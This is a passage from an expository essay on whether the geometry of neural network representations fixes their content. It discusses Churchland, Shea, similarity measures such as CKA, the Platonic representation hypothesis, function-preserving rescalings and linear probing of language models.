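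A defender of functional role could use this argument, but Fodor and Lepore apply it only to brain states. They say in a footnote that they are not suggesting that contents depend on functions.

### Same clusters, different arrangement

Shea thinks that Fodor and Lepore's objection assumes that each hidden unit is a dimension with its own meaning. On his theory, clusters have contents but individual units don't, so adding a unit needn't change what the layer represents. A network with 5 hidden units and one with 50 can sort the same samples into the same clusters, and those clusters then have the same contents. His theory also includes a condition for when contents are identical, so it avoids the complaint that similarity makes no sense without identity.

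On this theory, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure is good evidence of shared content, but only under the conditions of their experiments. The networks responded to the same samples and gave the same outputs. If they also have the same clusters, nothing remains that could make their contents differ. This reasoning depends on the networks sharing causes and uses, so it gives no reason to think that matching geometry alone would be enough.

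Shea also thinks the measure is too strict, because two networks could have clusters with the same contents but arrange them differently. Townsend's small face networks seem to be a real example. Each network had a cluster of vectors for each person and used the clusters to name people correctly, but the arrangement of the clusters differed between networks. On Shea's theory, the clusters in different networks represent the same people, whereas on Churchland's, the networks have different concepts of those people even though they give the same names to the same faces.

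Shea's verdict seems better here. The networks' task was to tell people apart, which didn't depend on which people were close together. If the task had been to judge family resemblance, the distances between people would have mattered, and differences in those distances across two networks would have been a good reason to say that the networks represent the people differently.

### Different experiences of the same thing

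All of Laakso and Cottrell's networks learned from the same 627 samples. Calvo Garzón argues that this avoids a hard part of Fodor and Lepore's challenge, which they called the problem of collateral information. People learn about dogs from different dogs. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few may both be able to tell dogs from other animals, and we would normally say they share the concept, even though they associate very different things with it.

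Calvo Garzón imagines networks that learn to add two numbers, each between 0 and 0.5 in steps of 0.1, which gives 36 possible pairs. One network learns from five pairs spread evenly over the range. Another learns from 14 pairs, and needs more because most of them add up to between 0.2 and 0.4, which makes them less representative. He expects that both would learn to add, but that their hidden geometries would have a low correlation. He repeats the objection in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003).

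This is only a prediction, and it could fail if the structure of the task is strong enough to push networks trained on different samples towards the same geometry. Shea replies that even if the prediction is right, it matters only to those who think that a different arrangement means a different content. Churchland does think this, so it matters a lot to him whether networks with different experiences end up with the same geometry. Researchers have since collected much larger datasets that bear on the question.

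### Two modern measures

Neuroscientists face the problem of different dimensions in a severe form, because the measurements from a brain scanner don't correspond to the units of any model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities instead. For each pair of stimuli i and j, the researcher computes how different the two response patterns are, often as

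D(i, j) = 1 − r(**x**ᵢ, **x**ⱼ)

where r is the correlation between the patterns **x**ᵢ and **x**ⱼ. Doing this for the brain and for the model gives two tables, D₁ and D₂. The similarity score is then the correlation between D₁(i, j) and D₂(i, j) over all pairs with i < j, often calculated from their ranks. Laakso and Cottrell's measure is a version of this in which D is ordinary distance.

Machine-learning researchers more often use centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi, Lee and Hinton introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). First subtract each layer's average vector from all its vectors. Let K(i, j) be the dot product of the first layer's centred vectors for inputs i and j, and L(i, j) the same for the second layer. Then

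CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over all i and j. The result is 1 if the tables K and L are proportional, and 0 if the layers have no linear relationship. Kornblith and colleagues tested it on networks with the same design and different starting weights. For a layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be its counterpart, and CKA picked out the counterpart about 99% of the time. Some older measures usually failed.

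Neither formula mentions the readout, and the four-picture network, which uses only its first hidden unit, shows why that matters. We can ask how similar the whole layer is to each of its units alone:

| Whole layer compared with | Correlation of distances | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| First unit only (used) | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Second unit only (unused) | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The layer has a higher CKA similarity to the second unit, which the network ignores, than to the first. This is because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most, and the second unit's activity varies slightly more. The correlation of distances is slightly higher for the first unit.

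The two measures also often give different results from each other, as is common with such measures. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), classifier outputs are easy to compare because each output has an agreed meaning, while comparing geometries takes more care. For example, two layers may look different until one of them is rotated by 90 degrees. Every measure therefore includes a decision about which differences to ignore. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose also ignoring some of the exact distances, because noise and individual quirks affect them. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing dissimilarities pair by pair can't capture the overall shape of a space, such as whether it contains a loop. Anyone who holds that geometry fixes content has to specify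 which of these geometries does so.

### High scores between unlike systems

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues investigated why representational similarity analysis had produced contradictory findings, especially when comparing primate visual systems with artificial networks. They showed that two systems can get a high similarity score while responding to entirely different features of the stimuli.

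In one experiment, researchers trained one network on ordinary photographs and others on copies with a single added pixel whose location gave away the category, so that these networks could classify a picture without recognising anything in it. When the researchers placed the pixels close together for categories that were close together in the first network, the networks' geometries were similar. When they placed the pixels differently, the similarity dropped, although the pixel-trained networks were still classifying pictures by the pixel's location. They also found that a network relying on such a clue could match recordings from a monkey's visual cortex about as well as networks trained on natural images did.

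The pixels were artificial, but the same thing can happen by accident with natural images, because their features tend to occur together. Animals, for example, differ from machines in shape, texture, colour and background, so a system that responds to shape and one that responds to texture may both put cats near dogs and far from trucks. Dujmović and colleagues also found that the score for the same two systems can rise or fall with the choice of test images.

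A variant of the four-picture network shows this without any training. It has the same hidden layer, but its readout uses only the second unit and outputs "animal" when that unit's activity is below 1.6. The variant labels all four pictures correctly, and its hidden vectors are identical to the original's, so every measure comparing the two networks' geometry gives a perfect score. But for the car under the shaggy cover, whose vector is (1.1, 2), the original outputs "animal" and the variant outputs "not animal". To find a difference like this, a researcher has to use stimuli that separate the features or intervene on the units.

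The measures are still useful. A low score on well-chosen stimuli is good evidence that two geometries differ, and a high score is a reason to look for a common mechanism. But a high score can't establish that the networks share a mechanism, much less that their representations have the same content.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as models improve, the geometry of their representations converges on a single statistical model of the reality behind their data, even if some models learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a good enough model of either would recover the reality behind them.

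If this is right, Calvo Garzón's prediction is wrong for capable models, since networks with completely different experiences would develop the same geometry. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for variation. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the range of likely representations further.

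They also describe an idealised case in which the common geometry has a formula. Some models learn by pulling together the vectors of things that occur together, such as neighbouring patches of an image. For such a model, under certain assumptions, the dot product of the vectors for a and b approaches

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b together. If images and text are both complete records of the same events, they have the same probabilities and so lead to the same dot products. Huh and colleagues illustrate this with colours. Arrangements based on which colours occur near each other in photographs, and on how language models represent colour words, both resemble the arrangement that people perceive. The assumption of complete records is a strong one, as they acknowledge, because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture.

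"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" bases its main evidence on a measure of shared neighbours. For each of about a thousand captioned pictures, it compares the ten nearest pictures according to an image model with the ten nearest captions according to a language model. The score is the average proportion of the ten that match. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores. The best score was only about 0.16, so most of each picture's nearest neighbours were different in the two models. Chance would give about 0.01 (10/1,000), though, so the models clearly have something in common.

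Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris found support for the idea that different networks can share a meaning in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They worked with models that turn a whole text into one vector, and trained a translator to convert one model's vectors into another's without seeing paired vectors for the same text. They trained it to produce vectors that resembled the second model's and could be translated back into the originals. For some pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones (1 means the same direction), and the researchers could match thousands of shuffled vectors to their counterparts.

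Churchland's claim that we can match the shapes of two spaces without labels holds for these models. But they all learned from text, much of it probably the same or similar, so this result is a weaker test of whether different experiences lead to one geometry than a comparison of text models with image models would be.

Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on that comparison. Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. For example, when a space has many more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are all roughly the same distance apart, so any two sets of them get a high CKA score. For independent random vectors with p units in each layer and n inputs, CKA is about p/(p + n). Two unrelated layers with 4,000 units each would therefore score about 0.8 on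 1,000 inputs.

Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores for chance by shuffling one model's inputs many times and checking how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. With the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers suggest that models converge only on which inputs are neighbours.

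In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev, Ginosar and Efros question even the agreement about neighbours. When they increased the number of pictures and captions from about a thousand to millions, the agreement scores fell substantially. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a dog picture may just be a few other animals, so models can agree by recognising broad categories. In a large one, the ten nearest pictures might all be of dogs on beaches, so models have to agree about fine details. The agreement that remained was mostly about broad categories. They also found that newer language models didn't continue the trend towards closer agreement with image models.

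At present, the evidence supports modest convergence. Models trained on similar data can have geometries similar enough to translate between. Image models and text models represent broad categories similarly and place many of the same items near each other, but their geometries are much less alike in other respects. Townsend's small face networks were also broadly similar, with a high overall score, but their arrangements of the people were unrelated.

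### From a shared geometry to a shared content

If later models do converge completely, that would remove one of Fodor and Lepore's worries, that a holistic theory lets two thinkers share a concept in principle but never in practice. Complete convergence would also be hard to explain unless the geometry came from something the models' data had in common. That common source is most likely the structure of the world, so convergence would be good evidence that the geometry carries information about that structure. On the combined position, researchers would still have to show that each model uses the geometric relations.

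Convergence wouldn't determine what the shared states represent. Calvo Garzón makes this point with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", or it might mean a part that makes up 99% of a rabbit and is still attached to the rest. If the linguist reinterprets the other words to fit, both translations agree with everything the speaker says. Calvo Garzón argues that networks trained on the two versions of the language would develop the same internal relations, so we couldn't tell which translation was right even if their geometries matched perfectly.

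Putnam's planet raises the same difficulty as the rabbit parts, but with more ordinary contents. If one network were trained on photographs of lakes on Earth and another on photographs of the XYZ lakes on Putnam's planet, the photographs could be identical, and so could the weights. The geometries would then match exactly, and so would everything that happens inside the two networks. If Putnam is right about reference, one network's states would still be about water and the other's about XYZ, because the photographs came from different places.

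## Networks that compute the same thing with different geometries

Two networks can produce the same output for every input while their hidden vectors are arranged quite differently. Anyone with access to a network's weights can make such a counterpart to it. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, applied to networks, describes a different case, in which two networks are identical internally but perhaps differ in meaning.

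Take the four-picture network and multiply the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 0.1 and the second's by 10. Then divide each unit's outgoing weight by the same factor, so that the first unit's readout weight goes from 1 to 10 and the second's stays at 0:

| Input | Original vector | Rescaled vector | Readout total in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 2 |
| dog | (2, 1.2) | (0.2, 12) | 2 |
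| car | (0, 2) | (0, 20) | 0 |
| truck | (0, 3) | (0, 30) | 0 |

The outputs are the same as before for every picture. But the dog's nearest neighbour is now the car, about 8 away, instead of the cat, which is 12 away. Anyone who plotted the new vectors would probably group the dog with the two machines and leave the cat by itself.

The same holds when the network uses the second unit. In the version with an extra output for dogs, that output's weights change from 2 and 1 to 20 and 0.1, so the dog's total is still 20 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 12 = 5.2.

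On Churchland's view, the dog's vector now has a different content, because its position relative to the other vectors has changed. Yet the same pictures still produce it and it still leads to the same labels, so nobody using the network could notice the difference. This is a serious problem for the view. Rescaling each axis separately also disrupts Shea's clusters, though rescaling the whole space uniformly would not. On a functional account, the content stays the same, which seems more plausible.

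### How general the freedom is

The rescaling works because ReLU(αz) = α × ReLU(z) for any positive α. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and any bias by α multiplies its activity by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the effect. Each unit's factor can be chosen independently.

Smooth units like NETtalk's can't be rescaled this way, since doubling their weighted sum doesn't double their activity. But *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists two other changes that work with any activation function. One is to add a hidden unit with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0. The other is to copy a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Copying has much the same effect on distances as rescaling. With 100 copies of a unit, any difference in its activity counts 100 times in the squared distance, as if the activity had been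 multiplied by 10.

Layers without an activation function allow even more. If **h** = W₁**x** is the hidden vector and W₂**h** is the output, then for any invertible matrix Q,

W₂**h** = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)**x**

The new hidden vectors are Q**h**. Q can stretch, shear and rotate the space, so it can change any distance or angle. But it keeps straight lines straight, and a point between two others stays between them. Regions that are convex, as Gärdenfors requires natural concepts to be, therefore stay convex, but a vector's distance from a prototype can change.

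Attention layers in language models can compute the same thing with different geometries. They set how much each word's vector draws on the others by taking dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In standard attention, transforming all the queries by an invertible matrix and making a compensating change to the keys leaves the dot products the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a quantity changes when the weights change but the function doesn't, it is a property of those particular weights, not of the function. Any invertible linear change preserves the number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans, but only rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform scaling preserve angles, nearest neighbours and scores such as CKA.

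Even a rotation can change the results of a method that treats the axes separately. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied a method that uses a language model's activations to judge whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method shuffles the values on each axis and counts how many directions of variation in the real data stand out from the shuffled data. Karasan rotated the activation spaces of five models in ways that the neighbouring weights could undo, so the models' functions stayed the same. The method's result nevertheless reversed for a median of 26% of passages, while repeating the shuffling with different random numbers reversed none. Scores that don't depend on the choice of axes stayed the same and distinguished the passages about as well as the method did.

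### The same geometry with different functions

A single hidden geometry can also serve different functions, as the variant that read only the second hidden unit showed, and these functions can differ even on the original four pictures. If the four vectors stay the same, both hidden units have a readout weight of 1, and the output is "large" when the total is at least 2.5, the network sorts the pictures by size. The totals are 2 for the cat, 3.2 for the dog, 2 for the car and 3 for the truck. The network separates the cat from the dog, although their vectors are only 1.2 apart, and groups the dog with the truck, although theirs are about 2.7 apart.

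There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to four pictures, and a single output with a threshold can produce 14 of them from these vectors. It can't produce the two that separate dog and car from cat and truck, because the line from dog to car crosses the line from cat to truck, and no straight boundary can separate the two pairs. The arrangement of the vectors therefore limits what a readout can do. The rescaled network has the same limit, even though dog and car are nearest neighbours there, because the limit depends on which lines cross rather than the distances between points.

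### Which pressures tie geometry to the task

Braun, Grant and Saxe studied both kinds of mismatch in general, for networks with two layers of weights and no activation function. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but it still has a hidden layer with a geometry. It is also simple enough that they could write down every setting of the weights that gives the lowest possible training error. They prove that these settings allow almost any hidden geometry. In one demonstration, for a network that had to place items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without any loss of accuracy.

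Perhaps networks have to meet further demands that rule out the elephants. The smallest possible example shows which demands could do so. Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and its task is to copy the input. Its two weights, w₁ and w₂, must multiply to 1, so they could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. Both versions copy new inputs perfectly, so testing them on new data can't favour either. Noise in the input doesn't help, because both versions pass it on to the output unchanged. Noise in the weights does make a difference. If it adds e₁ to the first weight and e₂ to the second, the error for an input of 1 is

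w₂e₁ + w₁e₂ + e₁e₂

With independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average squared error is about 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²). This is 0.02 for the balanced weights and 1 for the unbalanced ones.

Braun and colleagues prove corresponding results for wider networks:

| Demand on the network | What it depends on | Does it tie hidden geometry to the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Low error on new data | The product W₂W₁ | No |
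| Robustness to noise in the inputs | The size of the product W₂W₁ | No |
| Robustness to noise in the weights | The sizes of the hidden vectors and of W₂ separately | Yes, apart from rotation and reflection |

Keeping the weights as small as possible also makes the geometry reflect the task, but the resulting geometry is somewhat different. In the hierarchy example, networks that are robust to noise in the weights give items similar vectors if they are close in the hierarchy. In networks with the smallest weights, the similarity between items' vectors depends on both their closeness in the hierarchy and the similarity of their inputs. So networks that compute the same function can have different geometries even when each geometry reflects the task.

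The proofs cover only linear networks, but experiments suggest the same is true of ReLU networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden vectors for 1,024 of the training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the network still gave every training image the same label as before. In another test, they rescaled units, copied them or added unused ones, in ways that preserved the function exactly. The altered networks were as accurate as the originals on new images, but lost accuracy faster when noise was added to the weights.

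Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend the theory to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes consists of adding, copying and rescaling the signals that hidden units carry. Among networks that solve XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, they found pairs that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated geometries. They also found pairs that compute different functions but have highly correlated geometries. The more units a network has beyond the minimum it needs, the more its geometry can vary.

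### Features that take up most of the space

Such networks are possible, but training might never produce them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports experiments showing a milder mismatch between geometry and function in trained networks that have not been altered.

In the basic experiment, a four-layer network is trained to compute two features from 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The remaining 27 inputs are irrelevant. The two features are statistically independent, and each has its own output, computed from the same final hidden layer. After training, the network gets both features right every time on new inputs.

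In that hidden layer, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that discusses the consequences for neuroscience. Variance scales with the square of distance, so changing the easy feature moves the average hidden vector about three times as far as changing the hard one (√10 ≈ 3.2). In a plot of the two directions in which the hidden vectors vary most, the vectors form two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature is not visible. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one.

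The small distances are just as important to the network's behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about one feature for every input by moving the hidden vectors along that feature's direction, without changing its answers about the other feature. The vectors didn't have to move as far to reverse the answer about the hard feature.

Part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features comes from the order of learning. Networks learn the easy feature first, and it continues to take up more variance long after they have mastered it. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap seems to exist because there are several ways to compute the hard feature, which spread its variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones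 present in half of them. In transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, features that the model had to output earlier took up more variance.

These biases are common but not universal. In one experiment, image networks with connections that skip layers favoured an object's shape over its colour, although they learned colour first. The basic network ended up slightly favouring the hard feature when it was trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

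In a geometric comparison, two networks that both compute hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computes only easy ones. A geometric theory of content would imply that a layer represents easy features more fully than hard ones, or that easy features matter more to what the layer means, though nothing in the network's task or accuracy supports either conclusion.

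The difference in variance affects the size of the push needed to reverse an answer. It also affects what a later system will learn from the network. The researchers trained new classifiers on the hidden vectors to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were good predictors, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. These effects are a good reason to study the geometry, but they concern what would happen under other conditions, so they don't make the hard feature any less a part of what the network computes now.

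### Whether training picks out one geometry

Churchland's case rests on trained networks, so a natural reply to the rescaling argument is that training wouldn't produce the rescaled network. Engineers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If a ReLU unit's incoming weight vector has length a and its outgoing weight vector has length b, rescaling by α changes the unit's share of the penalty from a² + b² to α²a² + b²/α². The new share is smallest when α makes the two lengths equal, so the penalty favors one scale for each unit. It also shrinks the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weights stay at 0. In the four-picture network, this would gradually bring the vectors for the cat and the dog together, since they differ only in the unused unit.

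Theiss and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights determines a unique geometry, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. Noise in the weights has a similar effect in linear networks. Since brains are noisy, this could help explain why different systems often develop similar geometries.

Some theorists think training favours particular geometries even without an explicit penalty. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights using a small random sample of examples at a time. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a proof about a type of deep linear network. Two such networks with different widths and depths, trained this way on different data, end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, apart from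 a rotation, even though most of the settings that minimise the error don't have this property. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, also reports that two six-layer networks became aligned in every pair of layers after training on differently transformed images of digits. But Ziyin and Chuang identify at least six ways the result can fail, and nobody has shown that it holds for networks like today's language models.

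Networks whose internal states have no simple relation to what they encode are rare, perhaps partly because computing with such states is inefficient. Lampinen and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Its intermediate states are of this kind, and it is too slow for many practical uses. They suggest that brains and trained networks may use simpler formats because they need to be efficient. But ordinary training doesn't make geometry a reliable guide to function, because the bias towards easy features generally persists even with a penalty on the weights.

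A more basic problem is that the reply concerns what training tends to produce, while Churchland's claim is about what makes a vector meaningful. Even if training always led to the same geometry, making a vector's position a reliable sign of its role, the rescaled network would still be possible and would classify the same pictures in the same way. If its states have the same contents as the original's, distances don't fix content, however rare such networks are.

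Yao and colleagues accept a related objection, that researchers study one particular trained network and its geometry is a fact about that network even if other weights would have done the same job. They add that anyone who attributes the geometry to something more general has to check that it is stable across training runs.

### Taking the metric from the network

The remaining reply is that ordinary distance is the wrong measure. It gives every axis the same weight, which nothing in a network requires. If the network's own processing determined how much each direction counts, rescaling the axes would make no difference. The repair suggested for Shea's clusters does this by applying the readout weights before measuring distances. Cat and car are then 1 × 2 = 2 apart in the original network and 10 × 0.2 = 2 apart in the rescaled one.

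Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for the right inner product for the final layer of language models. An inner product is a rule that combines two vectors into a single number and so determines lengths and angles. The ordinary one, **u**ᵀ**v**, is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Others have the form **u**ᵀM**v**, where the matrix M controls how much each direction counts.

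A language model turns a text x into a final vector λ(x) and has a vector of output weights γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x) leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary inner product to any other.

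Park, Choe and Veitch therefore needed a further principle. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. The difference between English and French is separable from the difference between male and female, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. Their principle is that the directions for separable concepts should be at right angles. They also assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept reveals almost nothing about its value on the other. From this they derive a family of inner products, and the simplest member is

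⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output weights across the vocabulary. The result is the same whichever A we choose, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors. The principle still leaves one free choice for each dimension, and the researchers say they have no principled way to make it.

The researchers tested this inner product on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts. For 26 of them, pairs of words that differed in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", pointed in a common direction much more than random pairs did. Most of the directions for separable concepts were nearly at right angles to each other. The researchers also used the inner product to convert a direction among the output weights into a change to the final vector. For the text "Long live the", the model's top prediction was "king". When they pushed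 the vector far enough in the male-to-female direction, the top prediction became "queen" and "king" dropped out of the top five.

The right angles are weaker evidence than the change in predictions. Golechha and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, and dividing by the covariance removes many of the correlations that would keep them from being so.

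### Whether the choice of metric concedes the point

It is easier to see what this inner product measures by looking at the matching distance between two texts' final vectors. The square of that distance is

(λ − λ′)ᵀ Cov(γ) (λ − λ′)

The distance between the vectors for two texts is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the difference between the scores the vectors give each word. Two texts are close if the model scores most words similarly after each of them, apart from a constant added to every score, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The distance therefore depends on what the final layer does with the vectors.

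In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that the natural geometry should reflect how a model uses its representations to produce behaviour. They treat two vectors as close when they produce similar probabilities. No single inner product is right everywhere, because the same small step can change the probabilities a lot in one region and hardly at all in another. They used this geometry to change verbs to the third person in a language model's predictions. Their method moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains" more directly than adding a vector did, which also raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to" along the way.

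For earlier layers, researchers can carry the output metric back through the rest of the network. *FishBack* (2026) gives the formula

G = JᵀHJ

where H is the metric at the final layer and J describes how a small change at the earlier layer alters the final vector. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the corresponding prediction in 11 language models. The metric predicted how much small changes to the activations would alter the outputs, and the median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.000. An older proposal also took the structure of activation space from later processing. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, divided activation space into regions according to which later ReLU units are active, since the rest of the network acts as a single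 linear function within each region.

Choosing the metric in this way solves the rescaling problem but weakens Churchland's explanation of generalisation. He said that a new input's vector falls near familiar ones and that nearby vectors have similar effects. If "nearby" means "having similar effects", the second half of the explanation is true by definition. The readout-weighted distance between cat and dog in the four-picture network is 0, but we need to know the readout to calculate it, so this only restates that the network treats them alike.

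The same problem affects evidence that models share a geometry. Picozzi compared ten language models by the distances between their next-word probabilities and found an average rank correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.62 for ordinary distances between activation vectors in the middle layers. The 0.88 result mainly shows that models trained to predict text make similar predictions. Since models can do that without having similar internal distances, the 0.62 result is more relevant to Churchland.

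On this reply, function determines which geometry matters, but geometry is still useful. A metric that summarises the effects of every small change in every direction is far more manageable than a list of those effects, and Picozzi's metric could be used to predict the results of interventions before anyone made them. The concession also fits the combined view, which already included the claim that relations among vectors matter only when later processing is sensitive to them.

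The metric reflects what a state does but not what produces it, so it still covers only half of the state's functional role. The original principle of Park, Choe and Veitch adds something else, but it isn't purely geometric either, because we have to know that "roi" is French for "king" before we can know that the directions for language and gender should be at right angles.

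## Information that can be decoded and information that is used

A metric taken from the readout shows which differences between vectors affect a network's output, but not how those differences relate to the input. To study that relation, researchers usually start with a probe. A probe's success shows that the activation vectors carry information about some property, but researchers have needed other experiments to find out whether the network uses that information.

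### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. The researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the layer's activation vector for each word, and labels each vector with the word's part of speech. The model's own weights stay fixed. For each label y, a linear probe computes a score from the activation vector **h**:

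score(y) = **w**_y · **h** + b_y

The probe turns the scores into probabilities by taking exp(score) for each label and dividing by the sum over all labels. Training adjusts the weights **w**_y and the constants b_y to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The researcher then tests the probe on words it wasn't trained on, measuring either this average or the percentage of labels it gets right.

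Harding explains how a probe's loss measures information in Yetman's sense, as a reduction in uncertainty. On average, the loss on new inputs can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation vector. If half of the inputs are animals, the initial uncertainty about whether an input is an animal is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right label a probability of 90% has a loss of −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, so the layer carries at least 0.85 bits of information about the label. A high loss is much weaker evidence that the layer lacks this information, because a better probe might exist.

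But the probe has its own weights, and the network may contain nothing like them, as with the probe on the four-picture network's unused second unit. Information about the input also tends to survive by default. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the vectors of a language model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Processing can't add information about the sentence, and if the vectors still determine the sentence, none has been lost. By this standard, finding that a layer has information about grammar is nearly trivial, like finding that a photograph's pixels carry information about whether it shows a cat.

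### What the probe can learn by itself

The paper concludes that researchers should use the best probe they can, because there is no difference in principle between finding linguistic structure in the vectors and learning the task from them. Many researchers, however, want to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe learning the task itself. To check this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every sentence. The language model's training did not depend on these tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising which tag went with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

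Their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, show how much this matters:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding which other word in the sentence a word depends on, a probe of that size did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first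 layer may make it easier to identify the word, which helps with both sets of tags.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one in the original way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of AI models, presents them as a baseline for probe scores. Some researchers now design controls to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where in the chain a state came from. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average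 of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

However, a control task can't show that the network uses the information. It rules out probes that memorise, and the probe on the second hidden unit doesn't need to memorise anything.

### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, removing the information about it should make the network worse at its task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the activation vectors' components along the directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes trained on the altered vectors until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words from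 the altered vectors.

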